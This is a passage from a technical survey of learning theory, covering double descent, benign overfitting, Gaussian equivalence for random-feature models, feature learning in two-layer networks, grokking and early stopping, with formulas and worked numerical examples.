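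At n = d, the limiting formula of Hastie and colleagues reduces to E² + σ²E = r²σ², which gives E = 0.39 in the example. If the true weights and the noise are both Gaussian, ridge regression with this penalty is Bayes-optimal, so 0.39 is also the lowest possible average error. A thousand samples are therefore enough for useful predictions, but least squares predicts poorly because it fits the noise. The penalty matters much less far from n = d, and at n = 100 it lowers the error only from 0.93 to 0.92.

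The best penalty λ depends on the signal strength and the noise level, which practitioners seldom know. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each sample after fitting it to the others, can choose λ without them. Hastie and colleagues prove that with isotropic inputs, in the large-size limit, the λ it chooses is as good as the best one.

Even with the best tuning, ridge regression can get worse with more samples. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a non-Gaussian example of this, in which the noise varies from input to input. They conjecture that the tuned model's test error never rises with more samples when the inputs are Gaussian with unequal variances, and numerical checks support this.

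### Unlimited samples and unlimited dimensions

If n grows while d stays fixed, g and the excess error both tend to zero. The classical statistical approximation to the excess error, σ²d/n, omits the factor 1/(1 − g). At n = 2,000 it gives 0.125, half the true value. At n = 1,100 it gives 0.23, while the true value is 2.5.

If d grows while n and r² stay fixed, g tends to infinity. The noise effect σ²/(g − 1) tends to zero, but so does the share of β that the samples determine, so the error tends to r², the error of predicting zero. The student still memorises every training label, including the noise, but its predictions on new inputs are close to zero.

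Neither limit shows the peak, which appears only when n and d are comparable. The second limit also differs from the infinite-width limit of a neural network, because raising d in a linear model adds both weights and input dimensions, while widening a network adds weights without changing the number of input dimensions.

### Double descent

Double descent is a pattern in which, as the model or the training set grows, test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. In the example, test error falls as the number of samples n grows to 500, rises to a peak at n = 1,000, and then falls again.

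Belkin and colleagues show the effect of model size with a target that depends on 100 input features, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. They fit it from 40 samples using a random subset of p features. The excess error starts at 1 with no features, rises without bound near p = 40, and then falls to about 0.63 with all 100. There is no first descent because random features never help enough to offset the extra noise while p is below 40. If the features are added in order of importance instead, the best model has at most 40 of them, so a larger model does better in this setting only when the important features are unknown.

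The second descent happens because less of the label noise reaches the predictions, not because the model memorises less. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), a minimum-norm fit stores the same amount of information about the noise at every model size past the threshold. With more features, the fit can spread the corrections for noisy labels over many small weights.

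Researchers knew about the peak long before it was called "double descent". Nakkiran and colleagues trace reports that more features or data can worsen performance back to at least 1979. Physicists described the peak in simple learning models around 1990, and in 1991 LeCun and colleagues connected it to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal introduced the term "double descent" in 2018. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recounts that they demonstrated the pattern in random forests, two-layer networks and random-feature models. Other researchers soon reported it in deep networks.

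### When fitting noise is harmless

A model can sometimes fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible, which is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this happens for minimum-norm least squares. The answer depends on the eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the true variances of the inputs along its eigenvectors.

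They measure how many directions effectively remain after the k largest in two ways:

$$\rho_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both numbers are simply the count of remaining directions. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which ρ_k is at least a certain constant multiple of n. With the largest eigenvalue fixed at one, overfitting is benign if three ratios tend to zero as n grows:

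- **ρ₀/n:** the total variance of the inputs is small compared with n, so that the fit can recover the signal.
- **k*/n:** the strong directions are few compared with n.
- **n/R_{k*}:** the weak directions are far more numerous than the samples, and none of them dominates.

The weak directions absorb the noise, much as the identity part of the kernel matrix does in Montanari and Zhong's model. New inputs vary so little along these directions that the absorbed noise hardly affects predictions.

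Suppose n = 1,000 and the inputs have 10 directions of variance 1, which carry all the signal, and 100,000 directions of variance 0.001. The weak directions have a combined variance of 100 and act on the strong ones roughly like a ridge penalty of λ = 100. With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the excess error is about 0.01 by a rough calculation, even though the model fits every noisy label exactly. With isotropic inputs of the same dimension, it would be about 0.99.

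Hastie and colleagues find a similar effect when the labels depend on a few hidden factors and each input coordinate is a noisy measurement of those factors. When there are many more coordinates than samples, the best explicit penalty tends to zero because the noise in the inputs already acts as a penalty.

Isotropic inputs cannot meet the conditions because all their eigenvalues are equal, which gives ρ₀ = R₀ = d. Recovering the signal then requires d/n to tend to zero, but an exact fit to noisy labels requires d to be at least n. If d grows much faster than n, the noise adds almost no test error, but the student recovers almost none of the signal, as in the limit of unlimited dimensions. If n/d stays fixed, neither source of error vanishes.

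When the labels are noisy and n/d is fixed, the excess error of an exact minimum-norm fit cannot tend to zero for any input covariance allowed by the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. They prove a lower bound on this error proportional to σ²n/R_{k*}. R_{k*} cannot exceed the number of remaining directions, which is at most d, so n/R_{k*} is at least n/d. The error can still be small if d is many times n.

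## Networks with a fixed random first layer

A linear model cannot gain parameters without gaining input dimensions, so linear regression does not show what extra parameters do on their own. The random-feature model, which trains only the output weights, separates the two, because p can be any multiple of d. Ghorbani and colleagues trace the model to work by Neal in 1996, and note that Rahimi and Recht later developed it as a cheap approximation to kernel methods. The kernel that it approaches at infinite width is

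$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x'}{\sqrt d}\right)\right],$$

the average over random weight vectors w of the product of a unit's responses to the two inputs.

When the input dimension is fixed, a wide enough random-feature model can approximate almost any function. But when n, d and p grow in proportion, it learns only the linear part of the target function.

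### Why the model acts like a noisy linear one

For a random weight vector, the number z = w · x/√d that enters the activation function is close to a standard Gaussian. Hermite polynomials are a convenient set of building blocks for functions of such a number. The first few are

$$\mathrm{He}_0=1,\quad \mathrm{He}_1=z,\quad \mathrm{He}_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad \mathrm{He}_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

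Each has a mean square of one, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Any common activation function is a weighted sum of them:

$$\sigma(z)=\mu_0+\mu_1 z+\mu_2\mathrm{He}_2(z)+\mu_3\mathrm{He}_3(z)+\dots,\qquad \mu_k=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)\,\mathrm{He}_k(z)].$$

The coefficient μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation. The combined size of everything beyond it is μ*, where

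$$\mu_*^2=\mu_2^2+\mu_3^2+\dots=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2.$$

For ReLU, the mean square is 1/2, μ₀ is about 0.40 and μ₁ is 1/2. This leaves μ*² = 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091, so μ* is about 0.30.

The same coefficients determine the kernel. Let t = x · x′/d be the normalised overlap of two inputs. Then

$$K(x,x')=\mu_0^2+\mu_1^2t+\mu_2^2t^2+\mu_3^2t^3+\dots$$

An input's overlap with itself is close to 1, so every term contributes its full coefficient and the nonlinear terms add up to μ*². Two independent inputs overlap by about 1/√d, so for ReLU at d = 1,000 the linear term is about 0.008 and the quadratic term about 0.00008.

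Small terms can still matter when there are many training inputs. An n × n matrix whose entries have size s and random signs has a largest eigenvalue of order s√n. For the linear term, s is about 1/√d, so this eigenvalue is of order √(n/d), which stays fixed in the proportional regime. The squared overlaps vary by only about 1/d around their average, so the largest eigenvalue from this variation is of order √n/d and tends to zero. The average squared overlap is the same for every pair and adds to the constant μ₀². The kernel matrix is therefore close to a constant, plus μ₁² times the matrix of overlaps, plus μ*² times the identity matrix.

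Training on one example affects the prediction for another only through the linear part of the activation, because the nonlinear part's response to each input is unrelated to its responses to other inputs.

The argument also works for pairs of hidden units, because their random weight vectors overlap just as little. One can therefore replace the output of hidden unit i with

$$u_i=\mu_0+\mu_1\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+\mu_*g_i,$$

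where g_i is an independent standard Gaussian number, drawn afresh for every unit and every input. The random-feature model then becomes linear regression on p noisy measurements of x. The claim that this replacement leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit is called Gaussian equivalence.

### The exact error curve

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the test error of ridge regression on random features when n, d and p grow in proportion. Their inputs and weight vectors are uniformly random points on a sphere of radius √d. The target has a linear part of strength r² and a nonlinear part of strength q², and the labels carry noise of variance τ². The error on the noiseless target approaches

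$$E=r^2B+(q^2+\tau^2)V+q^2.$$

B and V depend only on p/d, n/d, the penalty λ and the activation function. The nonlinear part of the target enters the formula twice, because it adds to the label noise and because the model captures none of it on new inputs, which adds a further q² to the test error.

The full expressions for B and V are long, but they simplify when λ tends to zero and p is below n:

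$$B=\frac{A\,n}{n-p},\qquad V=\frac{p}{n-p}.$$

Here A is the share of the linear signal that p random features would miss even with unlimited samples. It is above zero because the features are noisy measurements. For ReLU, A is 0.31 at p = 1.5d and 0.14 at p = 3d.

Both B and V diverge as p approaches n. Unlike least squares on the raw inputs, a random-feature model has a peak even for a noiseless linear target, because the share A that the features miss acts as noise. Mei and Montanari prove that both quantities fall steadily as p grows beyond n. They simulated a noiseless linear target with n = 3d, averaging 20 runs at each of several dimensions, and the results agreed closely with the formula.

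A ridge penalty lowers the peak. In Mei and Montanari's computed curves, choosing the best λ for each p removes the peak, and the test error then falls steadily as p grows. The lowest error always occurs when p is far larger than n.

Such a wide network may need no explicit penalty. As in the tangent model, the identity part of its kernel matrix acts as a penalty, here with λ = dμ*²/μ₁², or 0.36d for ReLU. In the earlier regression example with 1,000 input dimensions, the best penalty was 250, and the wide ReLU network already has an implicit penalty of 363, so adding more would only do harm. In general, the best explicit penalty is zero if r²/(q² + τ²) exceeds μ₁²/μ*², which is 2.75 for ReLU. If noisier labels bring the ratio below that threshold, some explicit penalty helps.

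The theorem holds for a fixed positive λ as d grows, and Mei and Montanari then let λ tend to zero. They conjecture that the exact minimum-norm interpolator has the same error.

### A target with a linear and a quadratic part

Suppose d = 1,000 and n = 3,000, and the noiseless target is a linear function of strength 1 plus a quadratic function of strength 0.5 with random coefficients. A constant prediction has an error of 1.5. With ReLU and a vanishing penalty, the formula gives:

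| p | Error in the linear part | Quadratic part acting as noise | Quadratic part missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 1,500 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 3,000 | diverges | diverges | 0.5 | diverges |
| 3,300 | 1.48 | 5.16 | 0.5 | 7.14 |
| 6,000 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 30,000 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| far above n | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

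With 1,500 trained weights, the network has too few to memorise arbitrary numerical labels for 3,000 inputs, but it still predicts worse than a constant. With 30,000 trained weights, it reproduces the quadratic part almost exactly on all the training inputs and predicts none of it on new ones, so it has memorised this part of the labels without learning the underlying rule.

No width or penalty brings the error below 0.5. At unlimited width, adding the best explicit penalty lowers the error only from 0.689 to 0.686. This limit comes from the number of samples as well as the fixed first layer, since the same kind of network can learn quadratic functions when given far more data.

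Mei and Montanari tested this with d = 100 and n = 300. One target was x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5. The other two replaced the noise with a nonlinear term of the same variance, (x₁² − 1)/2 in one and x₁x₂/√2 in the other. The theory gives all three the same error on new labels, and the simulated errors were very close. Their proof covers nonlinear parts with random coefficients, such as the one in the table, but the evidence for fixed functions like these two is numerical.

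### What the proofs of Gaussian equivalence cover

Mei and Montanari also prove that the Gaussian stand-in has the same test error as the random-feature model under ridge regression. Classification usually uses other losses, such as the logistic loss, for which the best weights have no explicit formula. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) assumed that the two models were equivalent and used the replica method to calculate errors for general convex losses. Other researchers then proved those formulas for the Gaussian stand-in, but did not settle whether the stand-in matched the original network.

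Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved for a broad class of smooth convex losses that replacing the nonlinear features with matching Gaussian ones leaves the training and test errors asymptotically unchanged. Their proof replaces the training samples one at a time. Removing one sample barely changes the fitted weights, and the network's output on that sample is close to Gaussian because it is a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms. Each replacement therefore changes the result so little that the combined effect of all n replacements vanishes as n grows.

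Hu and Lu's theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian weight vectors, and labels that depend on the input only through its component along one direction. The activation must be smooth and odd (σ(−z) = −σ(z)), which allows tanh but excludes ReLU. They expect the result to hold for ReLU too, and in their simulation with d = 200 and n = 600, the ReLU network and its Gaussian stand-in already had nearly the same errors.

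Real inputs are far from independent Gaussian numbers. Goldt and Loureiro (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, study inputs that a generative model produces from random numbers. They give rigorous conditions for Gaussian equivalence when the generator has a single layer, and support the theory with experiments on deep pre-trained generators.

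Later work has applied the idea more widely. Schröder and colleagues used it in 2023 for networks with several random layers, according to *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026). *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* (2026) extends it to complex-valued features. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) gives results for networks trained on altered copies of their examples, and these results hold at finite n, d and p, not only in the limit.

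### Unlimited samples and unlimited width

Ghorbani and colleagues study the same model in two simpler limits. With unlimited samples, only the number of features, p, restricts what the model can learn. If p lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and is not too close to either end, the model learns only the part of the target that polynomials of degree ℓ can express. At unlimited width, the same rule holds with the number of samples, n, in place of p.

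The two results mirror each other because a kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, each depending on the overlap between the new input and one training input. This makes it a random-feature model whose n random weight vectors are the training inputs, so a bound on what p random features can express also bounds what a kernel method can learn from n samples.

The powers of d follow from the eigenvalue estimate. For two different inputs, the degree-ℓ term of the kernel has size d^(−ℓ/2), so its contribution is of order √(n/d^ℓ), which is negligible until n is comparable to d^ℓ. At d = 1,000, learning a general quadratic function requires on the order of a million samples and a million features.

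The rule has an exception for activations that lack some Hermite terms. ReLU has no odd terms from degree three upwards, so a network with random ReLU features cannot fit the cubic part of a target, however many features it has. Shifting ReLU slightly, as Ghorbani and colleagues do in their experiments, adds the missing terms.

Changing the architecture does not help if the network stays close to its linear approximation. The tangent model follows the same rule if p is the total number of its trained weights. Infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth also have the same sample requirement if they behave like their tangent model. No such network can predict the target x₁³ − 3x₁ better than a constant does until n is close to d³.

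Ghorbani and colleagues conjecture that when n and p are both finite, the smaller of them determines the degree. According to Wen and colleagues, *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) proves Gaussian equivalence for ridge regression when n and p grow as possibly different powers of d.

The limits of unlimited samples and unlimited features do not describe models in which the numbers of samples (n) and features (p) are comparable. For a ReLU model with a vanishing penalty and a noiseless linear target in d dimensions, the error is 14% of the signal when p = 3d and samples are unlimited, and 3% when n = 3d and features are unlimited. When n = p = 3d, the error diverges.

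Ghorbani and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression can fit noisy labels almost exactly with a negligible effect on its test error when n lies well between two powers of d. When n is proportional to d, the effect does not vanish even at unlimited width, as the table shows.

### Where the equivalence fails

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, let n and p grow as d², so that the network can learn quadratic functions. They compare two targets built from Hermite polynomials of degrees two and three. One depends on a single direction of the input, while the other spreads the same strength over random coefficients. Gaussian equivalence predicts the same error for both.

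In simulations with d = 50, the prediction is right for the random target. For the target with a single direction, it is right only if training and testing both use the squared error. It fails if the network is trained with the hinge loss, a standard loss for classifiers, or if test error is measured by counting misclassified inputs.

The failure comes from the shape of the network's output distribution. For the random target, the output on a new input is the sum of many small contributions, so it is close to Gaussian. For the other target, the output contains a sizeable multiple of He₂(u · x), where u is the target's direction. This term is quadratic in a Gaussian variable, so it is not Gaussian. The squared error depends only on means and covariances, which the stand-in reproduces, but the number of misclassified inputs depends on the whole distribution. The failure does not occur when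 n is proportional to d, because the network then learns no quadratic part.

Wen and colleagues fix the stand-in by keeping the target's few directions and the quadratic functions of them, and replacing only the rest with Gaussian numbers. They prove that this version gives the correct errors when the activation is a polynomial whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as d grows. The new version also predicts a classifier whose decision boundary consists of two hyperplanes, while the purely Gaussian version does not.

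Gaussian equivalence can also fail when the inputs form clusters. Wen and colleagues review studies of Gaussian mixtures, in which each cluster has its own Gaussian distribution. Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same covariance gives the wrong test error if the teacher's direction correlates with the positions of the clusters, or if the clusters have different covariances. Other numerical studies they cite found Gaussian predictions accurate for real data and for features taken from trained networks. Whether the predictions fail therefore depends on the data and the task, not on clustering alone.

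**Trained features.** Hu and Lu's proof requires the first-layer weights to be independent of the training data. Training the first layer on the same examples breaks this condition, and it can also remove the limit on what the network learns. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a target that is a single hidden unit, σ(w · x). If the unit is a ReLU and n is proportional to d, a kernel method of the kind above misses at least a fraction μ*²/(μ₁² + μ*²) of the target's variance, which is 27%. With n between d² and d³, it still misses about 3%. Under technical conditions on the activation, gradient descent on the weights of one hidden unit can learn such a target from on the order of d log d samples, because it can turn the unit's weight vector towards w.

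## Trained networks with few hidden units

To study how training turns hidden units towards the input directions that determine the labels, theorists use targets that depend on a small number k of directions,

$$y=\varphi(u_1\cdot x,\dots,u_k\cdot x)+\text{noise},$$

where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors and φ is a nonlinear function. The inputs are again independent Gaussian numbers. The hidden weight vectors w_i start as random vectors of length one, and unit i computes σ(w_i · x). Unless stated otherwise, m and k stay fixed while n and d grow together.

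### One large gradient step

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, work out what a single step of gradient descent can learn. Their network starts with outputs that cancel to zero, so the first step depends on the labels alone. Unit i moves along the vector

$$g_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}y_j\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j,$$

scaled by the step size and by the unit's output weight.

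With unlimited data, the main part of g_i would be a multiple of the average of y x, which is a combination of the target's directions and has length of order one if the target has a linear part. With n samples, g_i also contains random error. Each input has length about √d, so averaging n of them leaves an error of length about √(d/n). This error is comparable to the signal when n is proportional to d, and much larger when n is much smaller than d. Dandi and colleagues prove that n of order d is both necessary and sufficient for the step to align the hidden units with the target, if the step size is large enough (proportional to m).

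The average of y x is the same vector for every unit, so all the units turn towards the same line, however many directions the target has. The units differ only in how much their starting weights overlap with the target's directions, which is about 1/√d. This overlap enters the gradient through the quadratic part of the target, so the quadratic signal also has size 1/√d. The signal matches the sampling error, √(d/n), only when n is of order d², or a million samples at d = 1,000. In general, if the lowest-degree part of the target has degree ℓ, a single step needs n of order d^ℓ. If the target has both a linear and a quadratic part, the linear part dominates the step even with d² samples.

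After the step, Dandi and colleagues freeze the first layer and fit the output weights by ridge regression. A network of fixed width can then predict only the part of the target that depends on the learned direction. A network with m proportional to d can do slightly more. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂, the step learns the direction of x₁. For any fixed x₁, the target is linear in x₂, and linear functions are what random features can learn when n is proportional to d. For x₁ + x₂x₃, the product does not involve x₁, so the step brings no improvement over random features. Simulations with d = 256 showed a large drop in test error for the first target and none for the second.

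### Several steps, with new or reused samples

A network can learn more directions when it is trained for more steps. Dandi and colleagues study training that draws a fresh batch of n samples for each step, with n proportional to d. At each step, the network can learn a new direction if the target is linear in that direction when the directions already learned are held fixed. They call this a staircase property.

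The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂² equals √2 s + 2sr, where s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and r = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The network learns the direction of s in the first step. For any given s the target is linear in r, so the network learns r in the second step. Changing one sign gives x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂², which equals √2 s + s² + r². This target has no linear dependence on r at any value of s, and the network will not learn r in any fixed number of steps on fresh batches of this size. The proof covers polynomial targets and activation functions.

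Training repeatedly on the same samples changes which directions the network can learn. After one step, each unit's weights include a multiple of the sum of y_j x_j, divided by n. The unit's response to training input x_j therefore includes a term proportional to y_j d/n, because the squared length of x_j is about d. When n/d is fixed, this term does not vanish as d grows, so the next gradient weights x_j by a nonlinear function of y_j instead of by y_j itself.

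This slight memorisation of the labels can help. Suppose y = z³ − 3z, where z = u · x. The average of y z is zero, so a first step on the raw labels would need n of order d³ to find u. But the average of y³ z is 324, so a gradient that contains transformed labels such as y³ points towards u.

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, use this idea to divide the target's directions into easy and hard ones. If the target depends on a single direction, with coordinate z, that direction is easy when some function T of the label y makes the average of T(y) z nonzero. It is hard when the label gives no information about the sign of z, as with y = z². If there are several directions, one is hard when its coordinate still averages to zero given the label and all the other coordinates. For a typical target that is symmetric in z₁ and z₂, the sum z₁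 + z₂ is easy and the difference z₁ − z₂ is hard. "Hard" here does not have its usual meaning from complexity theory.

Earlier work reviewed by Montanari and Wang proved that a suitable two-layer network starts to learn the easy directions within a fixed number of steps at any positive n/d. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the overlap between the hidden weights and the hard directions tends to zero as n and d grow, whatever the value of n/d. The weights still change during those steps and overfit the training data to some extent.

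### A threshold in the curvature of the loss

Hard directions can be learned later, through the curvature of the training loss. Once the easy directions are in place, the gradient becomes small and the network is near a saddle, a point from which the loss falls along some directions and rises along others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, shows which are which: an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is a direction of descent. For a network with one hidden unit, the Hessian has the form

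$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,x_ix_i^{\mathsf T},$$

where the number g_i depends on the label y_i and the unit's current response to x_i.

Suppose again that y = (u · x)². The network's output is too low on samples with large labels, so these samples tend to have negative g_i if the activation curves upwards. They also have a large component along u, so the curvature is lower along u than in other directions. With finite n/d, though, sampling error spreads the eigenvalues over a wide band, much as it does for a sample covariance matrix in linear regression. The eigenvalue corresponding to u separates from this band only if n/d is large enough.

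Montanari and Wang prove that the change is sharp. Above a threshold value of n/d, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions, while below the threshold none of the lowest eigenvectors overlaps with them. The theorem holds at each fixed number of steps, and it extends to a limiting threshold for long training if the early dynamics settle down. The proof is difficult because the Hessian is evaluated at weights that depend on the same samples as the Hessian itself. The result covers networks with one hidden unit and very wide networks, where m goes to infinity after n and d, but not intermediate widths such as m = 5.

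Montanari and Wang have a hypothesis about what gradient descent does next, which they support with a heuristic argument and simulations. The overlap with a hard direction starts at about 1/√d. If each step near the saddle multiplies this overlap by a constant factor above one, it reaches order one after a number of steps proportional to log d. A proof would have to cover that many steps, but the theorem covers only a number that does not grow with d.

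Other results show how the number of samples must scale but don't give an exact threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, prove that training the layers one after the other brings the test error to zero for generic targets, with n of order d up to logarithmic factors. In their proof, the first layer performs something close to power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's leading eigenvectors by repeated multiplication. Because the result includes logarithmic factors and unspecified constants, it doesn't determine whether a given network will succeed at, say, n/d = 3.

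### Phase retrieval with one hidden unit

Learning the target y = (u · x)² is a version of phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their sign. Weak recovery means finding an estimate whose correlation with u stays above zero as d grows. No method can do this when n/d is below 0.5, but a spectral method can when n/d is above 0.5. It applies a well-chosen function to the labels, uses the results as the weights g_i in a matrix like H, and takes an eigenvector with an extreme eigenvalue as the estimate of u.

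Montanari and Wang trained small networks on this target with d between 1,000 and 4,000. They trained only the first layer and used the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. They ran 60 trials at each setting and counted a trial as a success if the correlation with u reached 0.5. GeLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

| Method | n/d needed | p | n/p at that point |
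|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible method | 0.5 | – | – |
| One GeLU unit, started from the spectral estimate | about 1.2 | d | about 1.2 |
| One unit with a nearly quadratic activation, random start | 3.6 | d | 3.6 |
| One GeLU unit, random start | 6.0 | d | 6.0 |
| Five GeLU units, random start | about 3.5 | 5d | about 0.7 |

The theory predicts 3.6 and 6.0 for the single units with random starts, and the success rate in the simulations rose steeply around those values. The figure for five units comes only from simulation.

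The GeLU unit needs twelve times as many samples as the best method because gradient descent acts like a spectral method with a poorly chosen function of the labels. The activation, the loss and the early training steps determine that function, which is not tuned for detecting u. Early overfitting raises the predicted threshold for the GeLU unit from n/d = 4.35 at the random starting weights to 5.85 after ten steps, and the threshold levels off near 6.05. At moderate d the two phases of training overlap, so a network may sometimes succeed slightly below the limiting threshold.

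A network can fail to learn the task even when it has no room to memorise the training labels. With d = 5,000 and n/d = 5, the single GeLU unit has 5,000 trained weights, too few to fit arbitrary numerical labels exactly on 25,000 samples, yet its correlation with u stayed near zero throughout training. The five-unit network succeeds at n/d of about 3.5, where it has more trained weights than samples. In this task extra parameters helped the network to find the feature, although part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counts a success if any of the five units aligns with u. The threshold rose slightly when Montanari and Wang increased m and d together with m/d fixed at 0.01, but its behaviour at larger widths is unknown.

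### Grokking

Grokking is a late, often abrupt drop in test error after a long period in which the network has improved only on its training data. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets. Montanari and Wang reproduce it with a single GeLU unit on phase retrieval.

One run used 87,500 samples with d = 5,000, so n/d was 17.5. At first the training loss fell, while the test loss stayed near its starting value and the unit's weights remained almost perpendicular to u. The unit was fitting accidental features of the sample. Around step 80 the weights turned towards u, the test loss dropped, and the gap between the two losses closed. Both settled near 0.6 rather than zero because one GeLU unit cannot represent a square exactly.

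The threshold explains why the delay depends on n/d. The descent direction exists only above n/d = 6, and just above that ratio the isolated eigenvalue is barely separate from the band, so training escapes the saddle slowly. In runs with d = 5,000, the unit learned nothing at n/d = 5, but turned towards u after about 300 steps at n/d = 10 and about 100 steps at n/d = 15. At n/d = 50 it learned quickly, and the generalisation gap was negligible throughout. Grokking is therefore most visible at moderate multiples of the threshold, where there are enough samples to find the feature but few enough for early overfitting to show.

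The same two-stage pattern appeared with ReLU and with the nearly quadratic activation. With at least ten samples per weight, none of these units could have memorised its training labels, so grokking can occur without a network first fitting the training set exactly. It is still not known whether a hard direction in this sense also causes the delay on algorithmic data, where the inputs are far from Gaussian.

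### Learning first and overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani study networks with enough parameters to memorise the training data. They use the setting introduced earlier, where the output is scaled by 1/m and n/(md) stays fixed as m grows, and train both layers on noisy labels that depend on one easy direction u. All output weights start at the same value, and time t is a continuous version of the number of training steps.

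If the output weights start at a value that does not grow with m, an overparameterised network passes through three stages:

| Training time t | Typical output weight | Generalisation gap | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Negligible | The hidden units align with u |
| Between 1 and m | Between 1 and √m | Small but growing | Test error stays roughly constant |
| Order m and beyond | Order √m | Order 1 | The hidden units lose their alignment |

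In the first stage, training and test error fall together as the hidden units turn towards u. In the second, training error continues to fall slowly. In the third, training error falls to zero as the network fits the noise, and test error rises.

The size of the output weights controls when the network memorises noise. A theorem Bartlett proved in 1996 limits how closely a network of this kind can follow random labels when its output weights are small. To fit noise of standard deviation τ, the average output weight must be at least of order τ√(n/d). With d = 1,000, m = 500 and n/(md) = 0.3, √(n/d) is about 12. At fixed n/(md), the required weight grows as √m, so a wide network with output weights of order one cannot memorise the noise, even though at n/(md) = 0.3 it has more than three parameters per sample.

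The output weights grow slowly because the first stage leaves them almost in balance. In the limit of infinite m they settle at a fixed value. Montanari and Urbani calculate a small correction at finite m, which increases in proportion to t/m. It becomes important when t is of order m, and in their numerical solutions the weights then grow until the network can interpolate. Everything else in the network adjusts much faster, so at each moment of the third stage the training and test errors are close to those of a network whose output weights have been held fixed at their current value.

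In the third stage, the overlap v between each hidden unit and u shrinks to about 1/√m, while the output weight a grows to about √m, and their product stays near one. The network's linear response to u · x is proportional to a v, so it persists. The quadratic response is proportional to a v², which tends to zero, and higher-order responses vanish faster. The network therefore retains only the linear part of the target, much like a kernel method with n proportional to d.

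In one of the paper's examples, the target has the same shape as the activation function, and its linear and cubic parts contribute 0.90 and 0.17 to its variance. The noise variance is 0.09 and n/(md) is 0.3. In the wide-network limit, the mean squared error on new labels falls to 0.09 in the first stage, the lowest possible value. The formulas then give a final error between about 0.26 and 0.30, so the fully trained network does no better than the best linear predictor, which has an error of 0.26.

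**Large initial weights.** If the output weights start at order √m, the 1/m factor effectively becomes 1/√m, the scaling that leads to kernel behaviour. Within a time of order 1/m, the network learns the best linear approximation to the target, while its hidden weights barely move. They move substantially later, but perpendicular to u, so training error falls and test error does not. If the starting output weights exceed a certain multiple of √m, the network interpolates within a time of order one. If they are smaller, they first have to grow, which again takes a time of order m. In both cases, the network never learns the nonlinear part of the target. Whether a network learns the feature can therefore depend on the size of its starting weights, even when n, d and m are fixed.

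For each training sample, the error is a random function of the network's weights. Montanari and Urbani replace these functions with Gaussian ones that have the same means and covariances, which makes the equations for wide networks tractable. The equations are exact for the Gaussian version and approximate for a real network. Their predictions agreed well with the results of training two-layer networks by stochastic gradient descent, including runs with d = 200 on a target that depends on one direction of the input.

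Two results hold for the real network without the approximation. The generalisation gap stays small while t is much less than m^(1/4), and the equations for the first stage remain accurate up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). Both times grow with m, which confirms that overfitting cannot start early in a wide network. But they are much shorter than m, so the account of the third stage relies on the approximation and the simulations.

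### Early stopping and fresh data

Early stopping means ending training before the training error reaches its minimum. In Montanari and Urbani's setting, the best time to stop is the end of the first stage, when the network has learned the feature but its output weights are still too small to fit noise. Training to interpolation generally gives a worse model. At fixed n/(md), a wider network starts to overfit later, so the period in which one can safely stop grows with m.

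This advice works only if the direction is easy to learn. In the grokking run at n/d = 17.5, stopping after the test loss had been flat for 50 steps would have left a network that had learned nothing about u.

The first stage is also the only one that a theory of unlimited data can describe. In the limit of large m, the mean squared error on new labels during that stage is

$$\tau^2+\mathbb{E}[\varphi^2]-2a\,\hat\varphi(v)+a^2h(v^2).$$

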